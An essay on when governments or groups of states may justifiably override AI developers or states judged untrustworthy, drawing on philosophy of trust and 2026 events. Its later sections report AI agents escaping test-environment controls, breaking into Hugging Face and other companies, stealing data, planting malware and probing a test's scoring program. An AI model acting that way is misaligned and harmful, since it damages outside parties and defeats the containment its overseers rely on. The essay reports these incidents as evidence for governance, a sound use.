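# Justifications for Overriding AI Developers or States on Grounds of Untrustworthiness

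## What it means to override an AI developer or a state

An override is binding outside control that replaces a developer's or a state's own decision about artificial intelligence (AI) development against its will. A government overrides a company when it forbids the release of a finished model that the company wants to sell. A group of states overrides another state when it stops that state from building a model. Many who defend such measures argue that the party now in charge is untrustworthy because it lacks the competence, honesty or commitment that others would need to rely on it. In December 2026, for example, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the conduct of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed why nobody could trust him and why Congress had an obligation to pass laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).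 Much of the dispute over override concerns large inferences like this one, from one executive's conduct to a law for an industry.

AI companies still mostly make these decisions themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

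### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The boundary is not settled. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by what they can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computation. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) surveys the competing definitions and notes that some governments use a threshold of computation instead. The choice of definition determines which developers an authority has power over. A computation threshold is easy to check, but it goes out of date as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. A capability test avoids this problem but gives more discretion to whoever applies it.

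Developers produce a model through a training run, a long computation on many specialized chips that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts its data well. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the main stage, pretraining, as the most expensive and time-consuming part and the one that gives a model its foundational abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. A ban on release comes too late once the developer has published the weights or a thief has copied them.

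Computing power is the most tangible thing an authority can control, because advanced chips are physical goods kept in large data centers, while ideas and data are easy to copy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a possible government project to build AI that rivals humans in every cognitive domain, points out that a government could monopolize the necessary computing resources. That could amount to a ban on frontier training runs anywhere else, without nationalizing any company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar measure for a joint project of the United States and its allies. Chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips first, and perhaps only, to that project, and private developers would lose their place at the frontier even though no law barred them from it.

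Loss of control is the danger behind many of the strictest proposals. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Fines and lawsuits come after a harm, so they are of little use against one that nobody can reverse. This is one reason advocates of override want powers that apply before a model runs.

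Sovereignty is a state's right to govern its own territory and people without orders from outside. A company has no such right against its own government, though the law protects its property and liberties and may also limit them. Stopping a training run is the same physical act whether a company or a state is running it, but a government already has accepted authority to make law for companies in its jurisdiction, while foreign states have no such authority over another government.

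### The marks of an override

A measure counts as an override of an AI developer or state if it comes from outside that party, binds it against its will, and replaces its decision about training, using or releasing an AI system with that of a controlling authority. The authority may be a government, court, agency, international body or group of states.

Self-restraint is not an override because it does not come from outside. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but the company chose the delay and could have ended it. A voluntary accord, such as the one the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is not an override either, because it does not bind its signatories, who may walk away. An ordinary rule binds and comes from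 outside, but it leaves the decision with whoever already held it. For example, a company that must pay for the damage its model does has a strong reason to be careful, but it still chooses whether to release the model.

An override can meet all three marks without any judgment about trust. An authority may block a model because it is dangerous, whoever made it, or bind every developer of a kind with a general rule without judging any of them. For instance, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would override every company that wanted to build such a system, however scrupulous. A targeted control, by contrast, restricts one named developer or state and rests on a finding of untrustworthiness, which is an authority's decision that others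 cannot rely on that party in a stated matter.

### Who overrides whom

Override occurs in three relations, and the most familiar is a government overriding a company. The government makes the law under which the company exists and has courts and police to enforce its orders. It is usually also much stronger than the company, though Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, doubts that this will last. She argues that if AI comes to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast lead in capability. The police and the military might then depend wholly on one company's systems for protection, even against that company, which would leave the government with a legal power to override it but little ability to use that power.

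An international body may also have authority over a state. Proposals of this type include an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a treaty modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The body overrides a state when its decision binds a government that now objects or that never joined. States join treaties by consent, so an inspection that a member has agreed to and still accepts is not an override.

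In the remaining relation, one state or group of states acts on another with no common authority above them, usually through export controls. According to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centers. Such controls are a borderline case of overriding, because China would still decide what to train but would have less computing power to do it. The harder it is to replace the withheld chips, the closer the controls come to a ban on training.

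A government can also restrict private developers abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines an American emergency law that lets the president control transactions with foreign persons, and that could cover foreigners who rent American computing power. The law works only during a declared national emergency, and critics could call a permanent emergency an overreach. Such a measure targets a company, but the company's home government may well regard it as an intrusion on its jurisdiction.

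### A scale of severity

Outside control ranges from demanding information to using force. The table shows how much control each measure takes from the developer or state.

| Measure | What the controlling authority decides | What the developer or state still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | Which facts the party must report | Whether to train, use and release |
| Compulsory inspection | Who may enter, test and examine | The same, under observation |
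| Delay or conditions | When, or with which safeguards, a model may run | Whether to build it at all |
| Block on release or use | Whether a model reaches its users | Research and further training |
| Block on a training run | Whether a model comes into existence | Smaller models and other business |
| Standing veto | Any decision in a stated field | Daily management |
| Takeover | Everything | Nothing |
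| Force | Whether the facilities go on working | Whatever it can rebuild |

Disclosure and inspection fall short of override because neither replaces a decision. They belong on the scale because an authority needs information about a model to judge whether to block it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies that trained large models to share the results of their safety tests with the government, until a later administration withdrew the order. Override begins with delay. A developer that wants to use its new model immediately, but must by law wait two or three months, no longer decides the timing, even if it still makes every other decision.

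Blocks on release have already happened. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI #173* that officials cited a "jailbreak", a way around the model's refusals, and that Anthropic saw no need to withdraw the model over it. All three marks are present: an outside authority, an unwilling company and a decision about use that the company no longer made. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reported that two critics of the takedown, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, called it an escalation of government intervention. A block on a training run goes further because it keeps the model from existing at all, which prevents leaks but also prevents anyone from learning from the model.

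A golden share, a special holding that would give a government a veto when a company's plans threaten public safety, falls between a block and a takeover. Kim mentions it in *Why we need a TVA for AI* as one of the ideas now in circulation. For the strongest domestic interventions, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three routes: a government may nationalize AI developers, start its own project, or partner with private firms. Only nationalization takes a company's decisions away outright. A public project leaves private developers free unless the government also denies them chips or forbids them to compete, and a partnership overrides a firm only if the government forces the firm to join. Open advocates of nationalization include Ackerman, who in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Thierer,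 in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that every major technological revolution has brought the same call for central management or public ownership.

Force is mostly used between states. It includes preventive force, which a state uses against an expected danger that is not imminent.

The order of the table is approximate. A one-week block on a single model may burden a developer less than permanent on-site inspectors. Reversibility also matters, because a government can lift a ban quickly but cannot restore a bombed data center.

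### Three test cases

A government does not override a developer merely by refusing to buy its model, since the developer can still train the model and sell it to others. But a refusal to buy can quickly escalate, as it did in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic would not drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its vendor. But the government had also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military, and she held the broad measures illegal. Such a penalty leaves the decision with the company but punishes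 it for the choice it made. If no company could survive the penalty, it differs from an override only in form. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the limits. That would have been a full override, because the government would have replaced the company's decision about the terms of use with its own.

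A law can override a company that asked for it, because the test of unwillingness concerns what the party wants at the time of the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation that would cover Anthropic, Amodei's own company. If an agency one day blocks a model that Anthropic wants to release, the block will be unwelcome even though Anthropic supported the agency earlier. The law would also bind rivals who never asked for it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes an earlier version of Amodei's plan as the familiar tactic of raising rivals' costs, in which a company gains an advantage when the state imposes on everyone else a constraint the company has already accepted. Earlier consent does bear on whether an override is fair, since a company that asked for the procedure has less ground to complain about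 it.

A regulator that demands a safety report compels the developer to disclose information but doesn't decide what happens to the model. If the regulator can also reject the report and prevent the model's release until the report is satisfactory, then the regulator decides on release, whatever the procedure is called. Anthropic's own proposals of June 2026 include both disclosure and a power to override. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and a government agency could override them by blocking or withdrawing a model that posed unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft before they enter service.

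### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently the subject was largely hypothetical. In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of test environments and into outside companies' systems, and the heads of leading laboratories began to ask for limits on their own industry. Amodei wants legislation, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) observed, they left open how anyone would enforce those limits and what part governments would play. Public opinion had shifted too, and in a September poll that AP cites, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. After the November elections Congress had several bills and drafts before it, some of which would require independent evaluation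 or a "kill switch" for stopping a system after a breach. Binding law is still far from certain. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers 60 Senate votes for an AI bill within reach but doubts that supporters could find the 67 needed to override a presidential veto.

What makes a developer or a government untrustworthy, and what evidence could establish it? Would good evidence justify taking decisions away from a company, or only watching it more closely? Which legal powers could an authority use, and how successful was the US government when it used such powers against Anthropic? Does the authority that would take control deserve more trust than the party it would replace? If an argument justifies overriding a company, does it also justify overriding a sovereign state, when the available means range from chip controls to war?

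## What makes a developer or a government untrustworthy

Trustworthiness is a property of the party being relied on, while trust is an attitude toward that party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* draws this distinction and gives two clear conditions for trustworthiness: a party must be competent and willing to do what others trust it to do. An authority that finds a developer or state untrustworthy claims that the party fails one of these conditions. Philosophers largely agree about competence but disagree about whether it matters why a party is willing, so they would disagree about whether a company is trustworthy if it behaves well only for profit or only from fear of a fine.

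### The main accounts of trustworthiness

The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness in terms of self-interest. In a 2002 passage that InterPARES Trust quotes, he wrote that a trustworthy person values a relationship and therefore takes the other party's interests seriously: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." A software company that wants its customers to renew every year has this kind of reason to protect their data. It stops being trustworthy, in Hardin's sense, when it no longer needs them. A developer with a very large technical lead might no longer need its customers, or even its government. Hardin's account also gives bystanders little reason to trust the developer, because it has no relationship with them to preserve.

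The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hardin describes reliability, not trustworthiness. Its example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual fantasies. He takes enough of their interests into account to make them stay, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will. Kant's neighbors, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on his good will towards them. An indifferent developer would be untrustworthy on this account even if it had done no harm so far.

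For Baier, good will is not enough to make someone trustworthy. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions, because nobody left the nursery's color to him. A company that people trust to sell a useful product makes the same mistake on a larger scale when it takes it upon itself to decide how society should change. Critics object that people often trust strangers without presuming any good will in them. Baier later doubted that her account could easily cover organizations.

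The philosopher Katherine Hawley argues in *How to be trustworthy* that trustworthiness is, at its core, a matter of avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Commitments may be explicit or implicit, and a role can give someone commitments they don't want. Her account leaves out motives, so a party that keeps its commitments out of pride or fear is as trustworthy as one that keeps them out of kindness. This is convenient for a public authority, which can compare what a developer promised with what it did without having to determine its motives.

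But a party can keep its commitments and still let people down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Andrew Kirton about a sailor whose ship sank, leaving the officers fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. The rescuers saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed. Similarly, a developer could fully follow its published safety policy while a danger grew that the policy's drafters had not foreseen.

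Other writers list the qualities that make someone trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, asks whether people are competent in the relevant matter, honest and reliable. She would not trust some of her competent, honest friends to post a letter, because they forget. In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a model based on ability, benevolence and integrity. They defined integrity as adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A selfish company that is competent, honest and reliable would pass O'Neill's test but score poorly on benevolence in the 1995 model.

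### Four failings and their remedies

A developer or state can be untrustworthy because it is incompetent, because it is malicious or self-interested, because it is willing to break commitments, or because its situation would prevent even a well-intentioned actor from doing what it intends. An authority that mistakes one of these causes for another is likely to choose a remedy that does not work.

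An incompetent developer wants to do what others rely on it to do but cannot. Its tests miss dangerous abilities, or its security staff cannot stop thieves from stealing the weights. Fines have little effect, since the developer is already trying. It needs better staff and tools, outside help or a smaller task. Overconfident developers are harder to help than merely unskilled ones because they do not ask for help. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes the person who "may also be terribly nice" but overestimates his own skills, and suspects that honest forms of untrustworthiness like this are much more common than deliberate dishonesty. The obvious remedy is an outside test of competence that a developer must pass whether or not it thinks it needs one.

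If a developer's fault is ill will or self-interest, giving it technical help would be a mistake, because that would make a bad actor more capable. An authority has to change what the developer gains and loses, through liability, penalties and inspection, or else change who runs it. It should also limit the developer's discretion. Baier considers a husband who discovers that only fear of sanctions makes his wife perform the duties he expects of her. If he has any sense, she writes, he will reduce his wife's discretion almost to nothing, because she could use it to change the balance of power between them. Baier regards a relationship that depends on threats as morally rotten, though she accepts that fear has a proper part in deterring crime. Her reasoning also implies a weakness in deterrence, since a party that behaves well only under threat has a motive to escape the threat, and a developer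 of powerful AI might acquire the means to do so.

A broken commitment is not enough to identify what went wrong, because incompetence and ill will both lead to broken promises. Readiness to break commitments is a separate failing, found in a capable and well-meaning party that feels free to revise its promises whenever it thinks it knows better. Suppose a company promises not to release a certain kind of model, then sincerely concludes that releasing it would make the world safer. Making the company more skilled or kinder would not help. The remedy is to prevent it from revising the promise on its own, for example through a contract, a law or a requirement that someone else approve the release.

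Punishing such failures too eagerly carries a risk. Hawley points to an opposite vice, the over-caution of people who avoid breaking commitments by never making any. If an authority treats broken voluntary promises as grounds for override and silence as harmless, developers will learn not to make promises.

Finally, a developer or government may be untrustworthy because of its circumstances. *How to be Trustworthy* (2019), the University of St Andrews' announcement of Hawley's book, notes her view that people in challenging circumstances face greater obstacles to trustworthiness. Similarly, O'Neill says in Times Higher Education's *Onora O’Neill* that very few of the politicians she has known are dishonest but many are under a great deal of pressure. For AI developers the usual example is a race, in which a company that slows down expects to lose its place to a less careful rival. Dismissing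 the chief executive would not help, because the successor would face the same choice. Restricting only that company could make matters worse by giving its place to the rival, so the remedy is a general rule that slows every developer.

One may doubt whether a company in this position is untrustworthy. It may have the good will that Baier's standard requires. By Hawley's standard it may still be at fault, because she holds that norms of both competence and sincerity govern the making of commitments, and a company that could see the race coming should not have promised to stop. Either way, others cannot safely rely on the promise, so the people who might be harmed need as much protection as they would if the company had lied, even though it deserves less blame.

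### Conditions that resemble untrustworthiness

Public distrust is weak evidence of untrustworthiness. O'Neill told Times Higher Education that many people have the "very miserable" experience of being trustworthy but not trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that negative stereotypes about whole groups often drive distrust, which is relevant to how people in one country judge another's government. An authority may also have no view of a party, and so neither trust nor distrust it. In that case it has no grounds for a finding, though it may have good reason to find out more.

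Danger depends on what could happen, whoever is in charge. A scrupulous laboratory that stores a lethal virus is more dangerous than a dishonest shop that sells pencils. If no developer should release a certain model, a general rule against releasing it is suitable. Untrustworthiness adds to the case for control only where the danger would be tolerable under someone more trustworthy. Proponents of override often confuse danger with untrustworthiness, and this can lose them the argument, because a company that refutes the charge of untrustworthiness will appear to have answered the charge of danger too.

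A party is unverifiable when outsiders lack the evidence to check what it does. *Trusting groups* (Bennett 2023) gives the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident can take the company's word, read the evidence it submits to the regulator, or test the waste water herself. If she can test the water, she hardly needs to trust the company. If she can do none of the three, the factory may still be clean. Lack of verification matters more as the stakes rise, since a reasonable person will accept an unsupported promise about a library book but not about a reactor. It can justify a demand for inspection before anyone has shown a fault. Refusing inspection becomes evidence of untrustworthiness only when the inspection would have been easy for an innocent party.

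Disagreeable values are harder to separate from untrustworthiness. People can trust even their enemies in a particular matter. Baier mentions soldiers who lay down their arms under a white flag and trust the other side not to fire. An authoritarian government may therefore be trustworthy in keeping an agreement on AI safety, and a democratic one may not. But Baier also holds that people reasonably stop trusting a party when they suspect that its aims conflict with theirs and that it will sacrifice their concerns. Conflicting values are then a reason for distrust even when nobody has acted badly. The 1995 model goes further, because its integrity component refers to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable.

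The conflict is easiest to resolve by asking how much discretion the agreement leaves the state. If a commitment specifies exactly what the state must do, such as shut down a data center by a certain date, the state's values matter little as long as it complies. They matter a great deal if the state has wide discretion, as it would if other governments had merely asked it to use AI for the good of humanity. In that case, however, it is more honest to say "we distrust its aims" than "it is untrustworthy", and whoever makes the complaint should defend their own aims as well.

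Sometimes a charge of untrustworthiness has no basis because the accused party never made a commitment. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley gives the example of relying on the noise of children in a neighboring school yard to remind her to take lunch. The head teacher does not let Hawley down by keeping the children indoors one day. By the same reasoning, a developer that never agreed to pause does not betray anyone's trust by training its next model. Its critics can answer that its role gives it an implicit commitment to the public. This answer is stronger against a company that advertises its own caution, at least if Clark (2024) is right that offering one's reliability to others as a reason creates an obligation.

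### Trust in one matter and not in another

Trust usually involves one party trusting another to do a certain thing, as Hardin put it. Baier similarly spoke of trusting someone with a particular thing that one values. The question "Is this company trustworthy?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the company is being trusted to do. A government might reasonably trust a company to report security incidents but not to stop a training run. Reporting an incident would cause the company some embarrassment, and outsiders may discover the incident anyway. If the company stopped the run, it could lose its place in the market, and only a few employees would know if it had quietly continued.

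A finding that a developer or government is untrustworthy should specify what that party cannot be trusted to do, and any resulting control should be limited to that. If a developer has shown that it cannot protect its model weights from theft, others have grounds to take over securing them, but not to decide which products the developer sells.

How much a failure in one area counts against a party in another depends on the kind of failure. Incompetence is often confined to one area, as with an excellent engineer who writes bad reports. Dishonesty counts against a developer in more areas, because outsiders rely on its word in nearly everything. Hawley observes that judgments of reliability also vary with the range of cases one considers. A company that has kept forty small commitments and broken the only one that required giving up a product launch has a success rate of about 98 percent.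 Its record on commitments that require a major sacrifice, the kind an authority worries about, is zero out of one.

### Whether a company or state can be trustworthy as a body

Philosophers developed these accounts for individual people, but a finding of untrustworthiness usually concerns a company or a state. Hawley doubted that trustworthiness, as distinct from reliability, applies to such bodies. She compared a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the designers and operators responsible for the reading's accuracy without supposing that the machine has made a promise. In her view, people who resent a misleading report can resent whoever contributed to it, even without knowing their names, just as they can resent the unknown person who wrote graffiti on their door. She added that little would be lost if we spoke only of reliability, because although we have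 no general right to demand reliability of other people, we may demand it of our institutions, or at least of public ones.

Bennett replies that organizations, unlike machines, choose their words and can intentionally mislead. He describes trust as reliance based on a favorable judgment of someone's commitments and capacity to act on them, and argues that companies and governments have both. But he concedes part of Hawley's case. Many people were angry at BP after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but its negligence might have come from incompetence, internal dysfunction or cost-cutting, none of which is a personal slight to the people it harmed.

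Hawley's doubt that a company can be untrustworthy in the full sense matters less for override than for blame. An authority deciding whether to leave a model in a company's hands needs to know how the company will behave, and an unreliable company is a problem whether or not it can betray anyone. But if only individuals can be untrustworthy in the full sense, penalties should fall on the people responsible, and a fine that shareholders pay does not punish them.

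A change of leadership can also affect whether a developer or government is trustworthy. A company's contracts still bind it under a new chief executive, and a treaty generally still binds a state under a new government, but the new leaders may not share their predecessors' will to keep those commitments. Whether a finding of untrustworthiness should outlast the leaders depends on what caused the failing. If the cause was one leader's dishonesty, the authority should reopen the case once that leader has gone and no longer has influence. If the cause was the company's pay scheme, its owners' demands or a race with competitors, replacing the leader does not remove it. Hawley notes that in some organizations, such as a propaganda agency, people do their jobs well when the organization misleads the public. Replacing the staff one by one would not end the deception.

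A good reputation can also become outdated. A company that deserved trust under its founder may not deserve it after a takeover, and an election can suddenly end a government's willingness to honor a promise. An authority that relies on a particular leader's character loses that assurance when the leader is gone, which is a reason to prefer legal duties and inspections that do not depend on who is in charge.

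### Four invented cases

A developer can be honest but incompetent. Suppose one discovers, for the third time in a year, that it has tested the wrong version of its model, and each time it has told the regulator within a day. Others can trust it to report its mistakes but not to test its models. The regulator should have outside examiners do the testing and hold back release until they finish. Heavy fines would be counterproductive because they would punish the company for reporting, the one thing it does well. A ban on all its training would be far out of proportion to the fault.

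*The skilled deceiver.* Another developer passes every inspection while keeping a second set of records. Suppose an honest company has a 90 percent chance of passing an inspection, and this company has the same chance because it knows what inspectors look for. The regulator then learns nothing from a pass about whether the company is honest. It needs evidence the company does not choose, such as findings from surprise visits, supplier records or employee testimony. Once such evidence exposes the fraud, the regulator can no longer rely on the company's word about anything. Of the four cases, this one most strongly justifies a targeted control, but it is also the one an authority is most likely to discover too late.

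Two companies may each sincerely want to pause and still race. Suppose each values a joint pause at 4, racing while the other pauses at 3, a race between both at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to it and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pausing is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A company that believes its rival is 60 percent likely to pause will therefore race, even though both companies prefer a joint pause to everything else and neither has lied. An enforced rule that makes each company nearly certain the other will pause would let both keep their word, whereas a change of management at either company would not.

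The numbers apply only if the company really does like the joint pause best. If it valued winning the race at 5, it would race whatever its rival did, and its declared wish to pause would mean nothing. Outsiders cannot easily tell these two companies apart during the race, because both are racing. They can tell more easily when somebody offers a binding rule, because the sincere company has reason to accept it.

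Suppose a government trains its models at one closed military site. It has excellent engineers and strict safety rules, and it has never had a serious accident. It also publishes nothing, admits no inspectors and has signed no agreement. Other governments do not trust it, cannot verify what it does and dislike its politics. A finding that it cannot be trusted to prevent accidents would still be false. Foreign governments could argue instead that the danger is too great for anyone to run such a program unobserved. They would then have to apply the same rule to themselves, and offer a form of inspection that protects the state's military secrets.

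If the state refused even that, its refusal would begin to count against it. Its carefulness might also justify its neighbors in trusting it to keep its models from escaping, but they could still be wrong to trust it not to use them in a war.

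## How an AI developer's trustworthiness is judged

Outsiders cannot observe a developer's competence or good faith, so they must infer both from its conduct. They can look at whether it keeps its promises, how it reports accidents, what outside examiners and its own staff say, who inside the company can stop a release, and what it has given up for safety. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers, and both companies then disclosed the break-ins and paused some of their work.

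### Promises kept and broken

A kept promise is good evidence of trustworthiness if keeping it required a significant sacrifice and outsiders could tell whether the company kept it. Few of the promises AI developers have made meet both conditions.

The most thorough check covers eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two scorers working separately agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

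OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Meta scored 66.7 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent. The average was 53.3 percent. xAI has no score because it had not signed the commitments.

A zero on an indicator means the scorers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. Scores can also be too high. The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that made no models for generating audio or images received the points automatically.

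The results for model weight security show how much a single judgment can matter. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that scores zero in the text but gets full marks in the table. An authority could not fairly act against Palantir without finding out which score is correct.

Wang and colleagues based their method on a 2023 index of transparency among AI developers. EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, had criticized that index for giving too much weight to things a company can fix on paper without real change. The same criticism applies to the commitments study. None of its 30 indicators measured whether a company could contain its models during tests, and OpenAI, which scored highest, failed to do so in 2026.

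Promises to pause are more revealing because a developer has to give up a lot to keep them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, and it originally included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

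Anthropic changed its policy publicly, which is more honest than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it. A defender could add that promising to pause regardless of what rivals do was unwise from the start. But the change also showed that the pledge had never really bound the company, which could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

### Candor about incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

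The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face made it public on July 16. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Its prompt disclosure is evidence of honesty, but it took a week to connect the attack with its own tests, which is evidence of weak monitoring. An authority should judge the two separately, so that neither offsets the other.

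OpenAI's technical report in August made the monitoring look worse. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported that the behavior had emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs that its models were breaking out of test environments and had failed to act on others. Most of this information came from OpenAI. A company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, so such admissions are more credible than a company's account of its strengths.

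Anthropic discovered its own incidents months after they happened, and only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records. According to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models had then broken into three outside companies, stealing data from one and planting malware in another. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found, but a company that overlooks three break-ins by its own models cannot give much assurance that there were no others.

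Freedman and Hadfield emphasize that the public learned of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. No independent institution would have discovered them or required their disclosure. A developer that has reported no break-ins may have had none, failed to notice them or hidden them. Ranking developers by how many incidents they report would therefore reward those that miss or hide break-ins.

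Late notice is also hard to interpret. OpenAI was late to notify Australia of access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A delay like this can result from slow detection, cautious lawyers or a wish to avoid embarrassment, and an authority would need the company's internal messages to know which. Whatever its cause, the delay does harm because the affected government cannot protect its systems in the meantime.

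A company's candor will be harder to judge once reporting is mandatory. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, a new federal task force told AI companies in October 2026 to report rogue behavior and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A company that reports under government orders reveals less about its honesty than one that volunteers the same facts, though mandatory reporting protects the public better.

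### Outside examiners

An outside audit can confirm or correct a company's account of itself. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the models had done on the affected networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine the agents' behavior. In early accounts, including Freedman and Hadfield's, the models had broken in to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

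But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the examiners to consider only the events of July 7 to 13. Most of the warning signs that OpenAI missed came earlier. METR and Redwood could therefore say a lot about how the agents cooperated, but much less about why OpenAI had not stopped them in time, which is the only one of the two questions that directly concerns its trustworthiness.

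Anthropic has gone further by admitting embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company. Amodei reported in November that they had begun work. thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for this commitment but argued that neither was giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. He also doubted that written risk reports prove much. Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy a California law alongside the policy it treats as its real one, and he saw no way to specify a report that a determined company could not game.

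An authority reading an audit should know who set its scope, what the auditors could not see and whether the company could delay or edit the result. Even a thorough audit covers only a certain period. It can show that a developer followed its procedures in June, but not that those procedures will be adequate for a more capable model in December.

### What employees say

Employees know things that no outside examiner would think to ask about. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

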